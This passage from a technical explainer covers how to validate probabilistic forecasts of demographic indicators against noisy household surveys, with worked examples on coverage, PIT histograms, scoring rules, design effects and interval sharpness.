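Liu and Raftery then checked the forecasts for 2005–2010 against five successive UN revisions.

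| UN revision used as the outcome | Original method, 80% interval | New method, 80% interval | Original method, 95% interval | New method, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 92.9% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 2010 | 73.0% | 83.3% | 89.8% | 97.4% |
| 2012 | 62.9% | 79.1% | 79.9% | 95.4% |
| 2015 | 61.3% | 77.7% | 78.6% | 92.1% |
| 2017 | 62.4% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 92.4% |

The forecasts are the same in every row, and only the estimate of what happened changes. The original intervals looked too wide when judged against the 2008 revision, but were far too narrow when judged against the 2015 revision. The original method also took its past values from the 2008 revision, so any error in those values affected both the forecasts and the estimates first used to judge them. In Nigeria, for example, the 2008 revision put fertility at 5.67 children per woman for 2000–2005 and 5.32 for 2005–2010.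 By 2015 the UN had raised these figures to 6.05 and 5.91.

Coverage changed little after the 2012 revision, which suggests that a modeller should wait several years before using an official estimate as the outcome. The estimates for 2010–2015 in the main test were new when the 2015 revision came out, and are probably less reliable than those for 2005–2010.

In a simulation, the modeller knows the true value and can test credible intervals directly. For the preprint, Liu and Raftery created 1,000 artificial datasets that resembled Nigeria's. The 80% intervals contained the true past values 85.9% of the time, and the 95% intervals did so 95.1% of the time. For single five-year periods, coverage of the 80% intervals ranged from 72% to 95%. But the artificial errors followed the model's assumptions, so the simulation could not test whether those assumptions hold in Nigeria.

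*Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery, 2023) describes a version of the BayesTFR software that includes the new method.

### Comparing an old forecast with a later estimate

Modellers without an outside estimate can compare the old forecast with their own model's later estimate, as Alkema and Ann did for under-five mortality. Alkema and colleagues did the same for BMat, withholding the data from 2007 onwards and comparing the two estimates for 2007 in the 123 countries with withheld data.

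The 80% credible intervals from the old fit contained the new estimate in 91% of developing countries and 84% of developed ones. In developing countries, the old and new estimates typically differed by 12%, while forecasts typically differed from withheld observations by 31%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the observations contain survey error and many describe years after 2007. Alkema and colleagues described coverage above 80% as "expected and desired", since it means new data seldom move an estimate outside its published interval.

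As a test of accuracy this comparison is weak, because the same model produces both figures and the new fit includes all the old data. In the simplest case, where all the errors are normal and the latent value stays constant, the new estimate is

new estimate = old forecast + K × (average of new surveys − old forecast)

K = v / (v + e²/n)

where v is the variance that the model states for its old forecast, e² is the variance of the survey error, and n is the number of new surveys. A model that is too sure of itself states too small a v, which makes K small, so it largely ignores the new surveys and its estimate hardly moves.

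The table applies this formula to the gas example. The correct model's old forecast has a stated standard deviation of 2 points and the overconfident model's has 1 point, but the real error is 2 points for both.

| New surveys in the country | Correct model: new estimates inside old 80% interval | Overconfident model: new estimates inside old 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 90% |
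| 20 | 83% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 48% |

With one new survey, the overconfident model does slightly better than the correct one. The comparison reveals the overconfidence only when the new data are good enough to outweigh the old forecast. Either kind of model could produce BMat's 91% in developing countries, most of which had few new observations.

The comparison still measures stability well, but to test accuracy the modeller should limit it to countries with plentiful or very precise later data, such as a complete register of deaths. Official estimates like the UN's fertility figures are somewhat more independent because analysts prepare them without the model under test, but they draw on many of the same early surveys, so they can share the same errors.

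### Scoring against outcomes measured with error

Weather forecasters have a similar problem, because instruments and reconstructions of past weather contain errors too. Their work on it concerns scoring rules, which give each forecast a number for how well it matched the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe. One example, written so that lower is better and leaving out a constant, is the logarithmic score for a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation t:

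log t + (x − m)² / (2t²)

where x is the true value. In the gas example, the average of (x − m)² is 4, and the expected score is best at t = 2, which is the honest answer. If the modeller puts the survey result y in place of x, the average of the squared term rises to 15.25 and the best t becomes 3.9. The score then favours a forecast of the latent value that is almost twice as wide as it should be.

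One remedy is to add the survey error to the forecast before scoring it, as in the simulation above. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that, in general, a proper score stays proper if the forecast receives the same noise as the outcome.

The other remedy changes the score. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, describe a correction that Ferro proposed in 2017:

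log t + [(y − m)² − ω²] / (2t²)

where ω² is the variance of the survey error. On average this equals the score that the forecast would have received against the true value.

Both remedies are fair, but neither recovers the information lost to survey error. Suppose a modeller wants to show that the honest forecast (standard deviation 2) is better than the overconfident one (standard deviation 1). The table gives the number of independent outcomes needed for the expected difference in average score to reach twice its standard error.

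| Method of scoring | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| Against the true values | About 28 |
| Against surveys, with Ferro's correction | About 400 |
| Against surveys, with survey error added to the forecast | About 720 |

The cooking-fuel test had about 240 withheld surveys.

Naveau and Bessac proposed a third score, which averages the ordinary score over the true values that are plausible given the survey result, instead of subtracting ω². They proved that its variance is never larger than that of Ferro's version. But to use it, the modeller must know the prior distribution of the true values. When testing a forecasting model, the modeller is trying to check this distribution, so taking it from the model would make the test circular.

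The amount of survey error also affects comparisons between models. If one model is scored on precise DHS surveys and another on a mixture of sources, their ranking may reflect differences between the surveys more than differences between the models, even with a proper score. The simplest protection is to score both models on the same surveys.

Ferro's correction also requires an accurate value of ω². In the gas example, a modeller who thought the non-sampling error was 3.5 points instead of 3 would subtract too much, and the overconfident forecast would get the better corrected score. It is therefore safer to estimate survey error without using the forecasting model. When two organisations have surveyed the same country in the same year, the latent value cancels out of the difference between their results, so the variance of that difference is the sum of the two surveys' error variances.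 Such pairs are rare, and a bias that both surveys share does not show up in the difference.

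## Coverage and how precisely it can be measured

Once the forecast for each withheld survey includes survey error, the modeller can count how many surveys fall inside their prediction intervals. The share inside may be far from the model's long-run coverage if there are few surveys or if many come from the same countries.

### Coverage at several levels and in each tail

Suppose there are N withheld surveys with results y_i, and the prediction interval for each runs from l_i to r_i. The empirical coverage is

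(1/N) Σ 1[l_i ≤ y_i ≤ r_i]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Two similar sums give the shares of surveys in the tails:

below: (1/N) Σ 1[y_i < l_i]  above: (1/N) Σ 1[y_i > r_i]

The modeller repeats the count for each nominal level, such as 80%, 90% and 95%. An 80% interval normally runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the predictive distribution, so if the model is calibrated, about 10% of surveys fall below it and about 10% above.

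The share of estimates outside a model's prediction intervals can be close to the expected total even when too many fall on one side. Alkema and New (2013), in *Global estimation of child mortality using a Bayesian B-spline Bias-reduction model*, removed all data collected from 2006 onwards and compared the resulting 90% intervals with later estimates from the full dataset. For the mortality rate in 2000, 4% of the later estimates were below the intervals and 5% above. For 2005, the total was again 9%, but 8% were below and only 1% above. The model had probably predicted a slower fall in child mortality than occurred.

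### The probability integral transform

Coverage at two or three levels describes only a few points of a predictive distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) uses all of it. For each withheld survey, the modeller computes

u_i = F_i(y_i)

where F_i(y) is the predictive probability of a result at or below y. With simulated survey results, u_i is simply the share of them that do not exceed the real one. If the forecasts are calibrated, 10% of surveys fall below the model's 10th percentile, 37% below its 37th, and so on, so the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A survey is inside its 80% interval when u lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so a histogram of u contains the coverage at every level as well as both tails.

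The table gives the share of surveys in each fifth of the histogram for four kinds of normal forecast. Percentages are rounded.

| Forecast | u from 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stated spread 25% too small | 26% | 16% | 15% | 16% | 26% |
| Stated spread 25% too large | 15% | 23% | 25% | 23% | 15% |
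| Too high by half a standard deviation | 37% | 23% | 18% | 14% | 9% |

Intervals that are too narrow give a U-shaped histogram, and intervals that are too wide give one with a hump in the middle. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) plots both shapes, each from 10,000 simulated outcomes. Bias tilts the histogram. If forecasts are too high, observations tend to land low in their predictive distributions and the values of u pile up near 0. The direction is easy to confuse, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes a pile-up on the left as a downward bias of the forecasts, the reverse of what the definition above implies. The same paper shows PIT histograms for two models that forecast influenza one week ahead in the 2016–17 season. Neither histogram had an obvious tilt, but both suggested that the forecasts were too spread out.

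u needs an adjustment when the data are counts. If a small country is expected to have two or three maternal deaths a year, individual counts have large probabilities, so u cannot be uniform even for an ideal forecast. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) recommends a randomised version, which draws u at random between the forecast probability of a count below the observed one and the probability of a count at or below it.

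The number of bins should suit the number of surveys. *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026) uses 1,000 bins and a chi-square test of whether the counts differ from a flat histogram by more than chance. With the 240 surveys of the cooking-fuel test, most of those bins would be empty. Five bins would hold about 48 surveys each, give or take six, which is enough to reveal a strong tilt. With 24 surveys, even five bins would look uneven for a perfect model. Formal tests of uniformity usually assume independent observations, but according to the scoringutils paper, forecast errors made on the same date may be correlated.

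Poor forecasts can produce a flat histogram. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) credits the method to Dawid and, later, to Diebold, Gunther and Tay, and cites an example by Hamill in which the histogram alone is misleading. To illustrate, suppose a third of the forecasts are too high by half a standard deviation, a third are too low by the same amount, and the rest have a stated spread 30% too large. The five bins then contain 19.8%, 20.0%, 20.4%, 20.0% and 19.8% of the outcomes, and the 80% intervals contain 79.8%, although every forecast is wrong. The errors appear only in separate histograms for each group.

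### The sampling error of coverage

If the withheld surveys are independent and the true coverage is p, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

For 95% intervals, the standard error of coverage is 1.4 percentage points with 240 surveys and 3.2 points with 45, the number at the five-year horizon in the cooking-fuel test. If each combination of fuel and area in that test had about 240 surveys, a calibrated model's coverage would usually fall between 92% and 98%, so chance could explain most of the published range of 92% to 99%. Coverage of 99% is harder to explain by chance, because it would mean that two or three surveys fell outside the intervals when about twelve should have. The intervals for at least one fuel were probably too wide.

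The formula works poorly when only one or two surveys fall outside their intervals. The exact method instead finds the values of true coverage that are compatible with the count. In one real test, 22 of 24 surveys fell inside their intervals, which is 92% and close to a nominal level of 90% or 95%. The lower limit is the true coverage at which 22 or more would fall inside only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true coverage at which 22 or fewer would fall inside 2.5% of the time.

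| Surveys inside | Measured coverage | Exact 95% confidence interval for true coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 22 of 24 | 91.7% | 73% to 99% |
| 43 of 45 | 95.6% | 85% to 99% |
| 228 of 240 | 95.0% | 91% to 97% |

A method with a true coverage of 80% would also do this well fairly often. Its probability of getting at least 22 of 24 surveys inside is

0.8²⁴ + 24 × 0.2 × 0.8²³ + 276 × 0.2² × 0.8²² ≈ 0.11

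where 276 is the number of ways to choose the two surveys that fall outside. So 24 surveys cannot reliably distinguish a method that misses 5% of the time from one that misses four times as often.

Published claims of good calibration sometimes rely on even less. Peterson, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating misclassification errors in the reporting of maternal mortality*, modelled how often death registers record maternal deaths under the wrong cause. They left out the latest study in each country, which gave them 20 observations to test. Two fell below their 80% intervals and two above, exactly as expected, and they called the model well calibrated. But with 16 of 20 inside, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The United Nations' previous method had the same coverage, also with two observations in each tail, although its typical relative error was 14.4%,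 compared with 6.1% for the new model.

The best nominal level to check depends on the suspected fault. If the stated spread is 25% too small, the 95% intervals contain 86% of surveys and the 80% intervals contain 66%. If it is 25% too large, the 95% intervals contain 99% and the 80% intervals contain 89%. The table shows roughly how many independent surveys are needed for the expected gap between coverage and nominal level to reach two standard errors.

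| Fault | Surveys needed at the 95% level | Surveys needed at the 80% level |
|---|---|---|
| Stated spread 25% too small | 23 | 34 |
| Stated spread 25% too large | 149 | 78 |

Intervals that are too wide are hard to detect at the 95% level, because coverage can exceed 95% by at most five percentage points. The 80% level is better for detecting them, while the 95% level is better for detecting intervals that are too narrow.

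### Several surveys from the same country

So far the surveys have been independent. In practice, if a model underestimates gas use in one country in 2014, it will probably do so again in 2016. Suppose each country supplies m surveys, and ρ is the correlation between one survey falling inside its interval and another from the same country doing so. The variance of a country's average contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and adding them up gives

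p(1 − p)/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses to work out how many more students a trial needs if it assigns whole classes, not individuals, to a treatment. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size. With 400 observations, five from each of 80 countries, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is

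400 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 133

The standard error for a 95% interval rises from 1.1 to 1.9 points.

Countries rarely supply equal numbers of surveys. Noonan (2026) replaces m with Σm²/Σm in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, which gives large groups more weight because they contain more pairs. If 40 of the 80 countries had two surveys each and the other 40 had eight, the average would still be five, but the adjusted value would be 6.8 and the effective sample size would fall to about 103.

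Noonan also warns that the calculation must use the correlation of falling inside or outside the interval, which can differ greatly from the correlation of the errors. If forecast errors are normal with a correlation of 0.5 within countries, falling inside a 95% interval has a correlation of only about 0.14, and the 400 observations are equivalent to about 255 independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 in falling inside requires much more similar errors, for example when several observations come from one survey that missed part of the country. The equivalent number of independent observations also changes with the threshold. In one of Noonan's experiments with groups of text from the same documents, about 1,000 rows were equivalent to 217 independent ones at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile.

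### One observation per country

A simple remedy is to keep only one observation per country, as Susmann and Alkema did. In the example above, this leaves 80 of the 400 observations and raises the standard error from 1.9 to 2.4 points. However, the modeller no longer has to estimate ρ, and countries with many surveys no longer dominate the result.

Alexander and Alkema recovered some of the lost information in their study of neonatal mortality, the death rate in the first month of life. They drew one withheld observation per country at random, computed the coverage, and repeated this for 100 random sets. The median coverage over these sets was 0.788 for the 80% intervals and 0.878 for the 90% intervals. Alkema and New had used the same procedure for child mortality.

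With many sets, the average coverage approaches

(1/C) Σ (share of country c's withheld observations inside their intervals)

where the sum runs over the C countries. Each country has equal weight, and every observation contributes. In the example with five surveys per country, the average is exactly as precise as the count of all 400, so it is worth 133 independent observations.

Drawing more sets does not add evidence. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note in *Model validation in machine learning* that repeating a random split of medical data shows how much the result depends on the split but adds no new patients. In the example, coverage would vary between sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is smaller than the standard error of 1.9 points because all the sets come from the same 400 observations. A modeller who reported this variation as the uncertainty of the coverage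 would be overconfident.

The neonatal study's published standard deviations, by contrast, are puzzlingly large, at 0.267 for the 80% intervals and 0.216 for the 90% intervals. Data existed for 183 countries, and if most of them were in each set, chance would move the coverage by only about three percentage points. The published figures may instead describe how much coverage varies from country to country. If the standard error is three points, the true coverage of the 80% intervals was probably between 73% and 85%. This is consistent with good calibration, but the estimate is not very precise.

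### Shocks that all countries share

Neither remedy helps when a shock, such as a jump in the price of bottled gas, affects many countries at once, because even with one survey per country, the surveys all come from the same few years.

Fosdick and Raftery (2012), in *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, estimated the correlation between two countries' forecast errors one five-year period ahead in the fertility model that became BayesTFR. When both countries had fewer than five children per woman, the correlation was 0.46 for neighbours in the same region that had not shared a colonial ruler, and 0.11 for countries with no geographic or colonial link. If either country had higher fertility, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.05.

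The fertility model's intervals for single countries had about the right coverage. But its 80% intervals for average fertility in the UN's 22 regions contained only 68% of the observed values from 1990 to 2010, and only 59% (13 of 22) in 2000–2005. The model treated the countries' errors as independent, so it expected them to cancel out in a regional average more than they did. Testing averages across countries can therefore reveal shared shocks that single-country coverage can miss.

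Even a correlation of 0.11 between countries' errors matters when it applies to every pair. Suppose 161 countries each supply one observation and the errors are normally distributed. The correlation between two countries falling inside their 80% intervals is then less than 0.01, but with so many pairs it reduces the effective sample size from 161 to about 72. For the share of countries above their intervals, the effective sample size is only about 21. A worldwide shock that pushes more countries above their intervals also leaves fewer below, so the total share outside changes less.

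Correlation between countries affects how to read the BayesTFR test with the 2003 cutoff, in which fertility was above the 80% interval in 24 countries and below it in one. If the countries were independent, the difference between the two tails would be about four standard errors from zero, strong evidence of bias. With a correlation of 0.11 between all pairs, it is only about 1.2 standard errors from zero. The model may have a lasting tendency to forecast too fast a decline, or fertility may have fallen unusually slowly across the world in those years. Tests on other periods could show which explanation is right.

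### How a total can hide opposite errors

In the same test, BayesTFR's 80% intervals contained 84% of the observations overall, but coverage varied widely between regions. The numbers of countries in the table can be calculated from the percentages that Susmann and Alkema published.

| Region | Countries | Below | Inside | Above | Coverage | Exact 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
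| Africa | 57 | 0 | 46 | 11 | 81% | 68% to 90% |
| Asia | 43 | 0 | 32 | 11 | 74% | 59% to 86% |
| Europe | 11 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 91% | 59% to over 99% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 97% | 85% to over 99% |
| Elsewhere | 14 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 93% | 66% to over 99% |
| All | 161 | 1 | 136 | 24 | 84% | 78% to 90% |

Africa's coverage of 81% is close to the nominal level, but every miss was above the interval. With a calibrated model, five or six of the 57 countries would be expected to fall below it. If the countries were independent, the chance of none doing so would be 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.2%. All the misses in Asia were also above the interval, and the chance of none below is about 1% on the same assumption. The true probabilities are higher because neighbouring countries share shocks, but the direction of the misses is more informative than the overall coverage. In Africa the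 median observation was 0.31 children above its forecast, compared with 0.15 for all countries.

The prediction intervals seem to have been too wide in Latin America and too narrow in Asia, and the overall coverage of 84% averages over this difference. In Latin America, 35 of 36 countries fell inside their intervals, and it is the only region in the table whose confidence interval for coverage excludes 80%. The intervals there were about 6.2 times as wide as the median absolute error, compared with 3.1 times in Asia. The ratio should be about 3.8 for normal errors.

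Europe's 91% coverage means very little because it represents ten of eleven countries, and one more miss would have lowered it to 82%. The test included only countries whose fertility was still in its long decline, which is probably why so few were European. Dividing the results into smaller groups helps find errors in opposite directions, but it makes each figure less certain, and with enough groups some will look badly calibrated by chance.

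Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Susmann and Alkema report that in Africa their B-spline approach reduced the share of observations above the 80% intervals from 19.3% to 12.3%. That is a drop from eleven countries to seven, and the B-spline intervals were about 17% wider. In Asia, the version they chose for their main results had 31 countries inside its intervals, one fewer than BayesTFR.

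## Why intervals can cover well and still say little

Readers often take good coverage as proof that a model forecasts well. The argument has four steps:

1. The 95% intervals contained about 95% of the withheld surveys.
2. They will therefore contain about 95% of future surveys.
3. The model therefore states its uncertainty correctly.
4. The model therefore forecasts well.

Applying results from the withheld surveys to future ones requires enough independent data and a future that resembles the test period. Three invented forecasters show how the rest of the argument can fail even with unlimited data.

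If a forecaster gives an interval of 0% to 100% for every share, the intervals always contain the survey result. Their coverage is therefore 100%, and a large enough test would show that this is above the stated 95%.

A forecaster can get exactly 95% coverage in the long run by giving an interval of 0% to 100% for a random 95% of the surveys and 150% to 160% for the rest. Yet none of these intervals has a 95% chance of containing the result, because each is certain either to contain it or to miss it.

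A more realistic forecaster gives every country the same interval, based on the spread of past surveys across all countries. Suppose the share of households that cook with gas averages 50% and varies between countries with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while each new survey differs from its country's usual level with a standard deviation of 4 points. If both are roughly normal, the common 95% interval is

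50 ± 1.96 × √(20² + 4²) ≈ 50 ± 40

A forecaster who gives every country the same interval, 80 points wide, can have 95% coverage overall. So can one who knows each country's usual level and gives that level ± 8 points, an interval only 16 points wide. The common interval almost never misses in a country usually at 50%, but misses half the time in a country usually at 90%.

### Too much coverage or too little information

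Intervals can be wide because the model overstates its errors or because its errors are large. Coverage can reveal only the first problem.

The 80% intervals from Susmann and Alkema's B-spline fertility model were probably too wide in Europe. With the cutoff at 2003, they were 0.92 children wide and contained all eleven observations. If the errors were normally distributed and matched this width, their median size would be about 0.24 children, but it was 0.07. Coverage alone could not establish that the intervals were too wide, because calibrated intervals would contain all eleven observations about 9% of the time.

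In the gas example, by contrast, the forecaster with the common interval correctly states how large the errors are. The variance of the survey results, 416, is the sum of 400 for differences between countries and 16 for scatter within them. A forecaster who knows the countries' usual levels has only the 16 left unexplained, while one who doesn't has all 416. Calibration requires the stated variance to match the unexplained variance, however large that is.

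Meteorologists call the explained part *resolution*, which is how well forecasts distinguish between different outcomes. Pohle (2020) extended the idea to all types of forecast in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* and argued that coverage tests and PIT histograms assess calibration but not the information in a forecast.

A study of voter turnout shows how large the difference can be. Niitsoo, Rebane and Jüristo (2026), in *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation*, simulated 11 elections in an Estonian population and checked the credible intervals of five models against the true turnout in each group. The table shows results for groups defined by two characteristics, such as education and nationality.

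| Data and method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 6% | 16.8 |
| Official totals only | 93% | 53.9 |
| Survey, then adjusted to match official totals | 92% | 23.2 |
| Survey and official totals in one model | 77% | 9.7 |
| The same, with a correction for who answers surveys | 90% | 9.5 |

Three of the methods have coverage between 90% and 93%, but their interval widths range from 9.5 to 53.9 points. Coverage alone would make them look about equal. Width alone would also mislead, because the two narrowest methods have almost the same width but very different coverage. The simulated data followed the assumptions of the method with the correction, so that method's result is a best case. When Niitsoo and colleagues applied the models to Estonia's 2023 election, the intervals based only on official totals often spanned nearly the whole range from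 0% to 100%.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the standard answer to this problem, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, so that the sharper of two calibrated forecasts is better. Calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness depends only on how concentrated the forecasts are.

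They showed why this rule is needed with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that changed every time. An ideal forecaster knew the current mean, while a "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run spread of outcomes, like the forecaster with the common interval above. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained 90.0% of the outcomes and the climatological forecaster's contained 90.7%, and both PIT histograms were nearly flat. But the ideal forecaster's intervals averaged 3.29 units wide, and the climatological forecaster's averaged 4.65.

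One of several objections to the rule is that the sharpest calibrated forecast is not always the best. Gneiting and colleagues only conjectured that it is, and gave counterexamples for weak forms of calibration. In an example adapted from theirs, survey results scatter around the centre of the forecast with a standard deviation of 4 points in half the countries and 1 point in the other half. For the first half, a forecaster uses an equal mixture of normal distributions with standard deviations of 4 and 2, which understates the spread. For the second half, the forecaster uses an equal mixture with standard deviations of 2 and 1, which overstates it.

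The 80% intervals then contain 66% of the surveys in the first half and 94% in the second, which averages to 80%. The errors cancel in the same way at every other level, so the PIT histogram is flat. The 80% intervals average 5.7 points wide, compared with 6.4 for perfect forecasts. A modeller who followed the rule but checked only overall calibration would therefore choose the worse forecasts.

The same example shows that the ranking can depend on the measure of sharpness. The mixtures have a 26% lower average variance than the perfect forecasts, but their 95% intervals are slightly wider, at 9.9 points against 9.8. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* describes average variance as a somewhat arbitrary measure.

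A stricter form of calibration removes the counterexamples. Forecasts are *autocalibrated* if, across all the times the forecaster issued a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. According to Pohle, Tsyplakov proved the sharpness principle for such forecasts in 2011 but doubted its practical use, because real forecasts are never perfectly autocalibrated. Pohle adds that forecasters may have to trade calibration against information. If one model's 95% intervals cover 95% of outcomes and are 40 points wide, and another's cover 93% and are 12 points wide, a strict reading of the principle favours the first model, but most users would want the second. Scores that combine coverage and width can make this comparison.

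Others doubt that sharpness is needed as a separate criterion, a view for which *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) cites Mitchell and Wallis (2011). One argument for this view is that a strict enough calibration test already exposes uninformative forecasts. For example, the common interval for gas use fails if the modeller groups the surveys by each country's previous result, because the surveys that fall above it come from countries where gas use was already high. But there are too few household surveys to form many such groups. The 2015 paper also acknowledges that its strict criterion, which requires forecasters to make the best use of their competitors' information as well as their own, is difficult to test on real data. Modellers should still report interval width, because it is easy to compute and doesn't require outcomes.

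### A 47-point interval for contraceptive supply

In *Bayesian probabilistic projections of proportions with limited data*, Comiskey, Cahill and colleagues (2025) forecast the share of modern contraceptives that the public sector supplies in each region of a country, for each of five methods, such as pills and implants. They trained their model on 931 observations up to 2014 and tested it on 338 observations from 2015 onwards, from 81 regions in 16 countries.

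The 95% intervals contained 93.2% of the withheld observations (about 94% in the paper's text), and the 80% intervals contained 82.0%. Comiskey and colleagues concluded that the projections were reasonably accurate and well calibrated, but the median width of the 95% intervals was 46.5 percentage points, nearly half of the possible range.

If anything, the intervals were a little narrow for the errors, so this is not a case of over-coverage. A normal 95% interval 46.5 points wide implies a standard deviation of about 12 points, but the model's root mean square error was 15. The published figure that half the errors exceeded 2.3 times the stated standard deviation is hard to reconcile with 93% coverage, though that calculation may have left out survey error.

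A forecast this wide can still answer some questions. Across regions, the median estimate of the public share in 2025 was 88% for implants. In a region with that estimate, an interval of typical width would probably lie entirely above 50%, so a health ministry could be fairly sure that the public sector supplied most implants. For pills the median was 51%, and a typical interval around it runs from about 28% to 74%. A ministry that expected 10,000 pill users would have to plan for about 2,800 to 7,400 of them at public facilities, and could not tell which sector would supply more users.

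The forecasts are also weak for comparing regions, although Comiskey and colleagues suggest using them to find areas for improvement. If the errors in two regions are independent, the forecasts must differ by about 28 points before the ministry can be 95% sure which region's next survey will show the higher share. Errors common to both regions would reduce this figure.

The test did not compare the model with a simple baseline, such as the last survey's value with a margin based on past changes, so we don't know whether that would have done as well. The four rival models were all variants of the same spline model, with median interval widths between 44 and 53 points. The model assumes that shares stay level on average after a region's last survey, so its central forecast is close to that survey's value. In Rwanda, the private sector's share of pills and injectables rose quickly after 2015,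 which a level forecast from 2014 would miss. Similar changes elsewhere may explain why 15 observations fell below their 95% intervals and only 8 above.

Comiskey and colleagues reported the width and wrote that intervals that are too wide lose their practical value. But they didn't say how wide is too wide, and they compared the 46.5-point width only with those of the other four models.

### Checking plots for single countries

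Stoner and colleagues checked for needlessly wide intervals by looking at plots for single countries. In their forecast plot for Ghana, the withheld surveys were generally well inside the 95% intervals, which widened with time but were "not so wide that they are impractical". They had made a similar visual check for India, using a model fitted to all the data.

Plots can show faults that a coverage percentage would not, such as intervals that fill most of the graph, a trend that turns sharply after the last survey, or a single faulty record that pulls the forecast off course. They also show whether the observations outside the intervals cluster in one fuel or at the end of the period.

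One plot is weak evidence about the whole model, though. Ghana is one of more than 150 countries, and Stoner and colleagues gave no reason for choosing it. The supply-share dataset lists five Demographic and Health Surveys in Ghana between 1993 and 2014, so the country probably has more cooking-fuel data than most. Forecasts are likely to be widest in countries with one or two surveys.

Even if the countries were chosen at random, the problem could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the intervals were uselessly wide in a fifth of all countries. There would be a 17% chance that eight countries chosen at random included none of these, and it would take 14 countries to reduce this chance below 5%.

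Interval width is also hard to judge by eye. Six fuels, two areas and 150 countries make 1,800 graphs, too many to compare from memory. On a vertical axis from 0% to 100%, an interval of 20 points looks modest, although it could mean that gas use will either double or halve. The graphs also show the later surveys, and points inside a band look like success however wide the band is. Nobody defined "impractical" beforehand, so no plot could clearly fail.

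Fuels that a country hardly uses make good coverage even easier to achieve. Any sensible model predicts almost no coal use in a country that has never burned it, with a narrow interval that nearly always contains the survey result. Many such cases would raise overall coverage and lower average interval width without showing that the model can forecast change.

### Stronger checks

The simplest improvement is a table showing the median interval width and a measure of spread for each horizon, with separate rows for countries with few and many surveys. Gneiting and colleagues recommend a *sharpness diagram*, a set of box plots showing the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the widths, because an average hides large differences between forecasts. For cooking fuels, leaving out cases where the last survey found a share below 5% or above 95% would help.

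The table should extend as far as the published forecasts. Comiskey and colleagues publish estimates for 2025, but the latest Burkina Faso survey in their data is from 2010, so the median width in their test may be a poor guide to the width of an interval 15 years past the last survey.

Comparing the widths with those of a baseline shows whether the model adds information. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, built this comparison into the definition of sharpness: a method is sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of naive forecasts. For household surveys, the modeller could proceed as follows:

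1. Take every pair of surveys from the same country before the cutoff, and record the change in the share and the number of years between them.
2. For each gap in years, find the range that contains the middle 80% of the changes.
3. Forecast each withheld survey by adding that range to the country's last survey before the cutoff.
4. Stretch or shrink the baseline's intervals by one common factor until they contain 80% of the withheld surveys, and do the same with the model's.
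5. Compare the average widths.

The 80% level is better here than 95% because the factor for 95% intervals would depend on a handful of extreme surveys.

Wind speed forecasts show why the adjustment to equal coverage matters. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts at a wind farm in the north-western United States. Persistence predicts that the latest speed will continue, with a spread based on its 19 most recent errors. The autoregressive method is a standard time-series model, and the regime-switching method adds data from nearby weather towers. The last column gives each width rescaled to 90% coverage, assuming normal errors.

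| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width (m/s) | Width at equal coverage (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 89.2% | 7.51 | 7.7 |
| Autoregressive | 90.4% | 6.55 | 6.5 |
| Regime-switching | 88.4% | 5.31 | 5.6 |

The regime-switching method has the worst coverage of the three, but at equal coverage its intervals are about 28% narrower than those of persistence and 14% narrower than those of the autoregressive model.

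Comparing the widths of prediction intervals for withheld surveys understates the difference between two forecasting methods, because both methods' intervals include the same survey error. If a survey has a standard error of 3.4 points, and two methods forecast the latent value with standard deviations of 2 and 4 points, the first method's prediction intervals for the survey are only 25% narrower than the second's, although its credible intervals for the latent value are half as wide.

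The modeller should also decide in advance how narrow the intervals must be to be useful, which can be worked out from the decision the forecast will inform. Suppose the WHO's business-as-usual forecast of cooking fuels is used to judge a policy meant to raise the share of households that cook with clean fuels by 10 points in five years, and one survey will measure the result. The 95% prediction interval should be narrow enough that, if the policy works as planned, the survey has an 80% chance of falling outside it. If the forecast distribution is normal, the policy's effect must then be at least 2.8 standard deviations. The standard deviation can therefore be at most 10 / 2.8 ≈ 3.6 points, and the interval at most 14 points wide.

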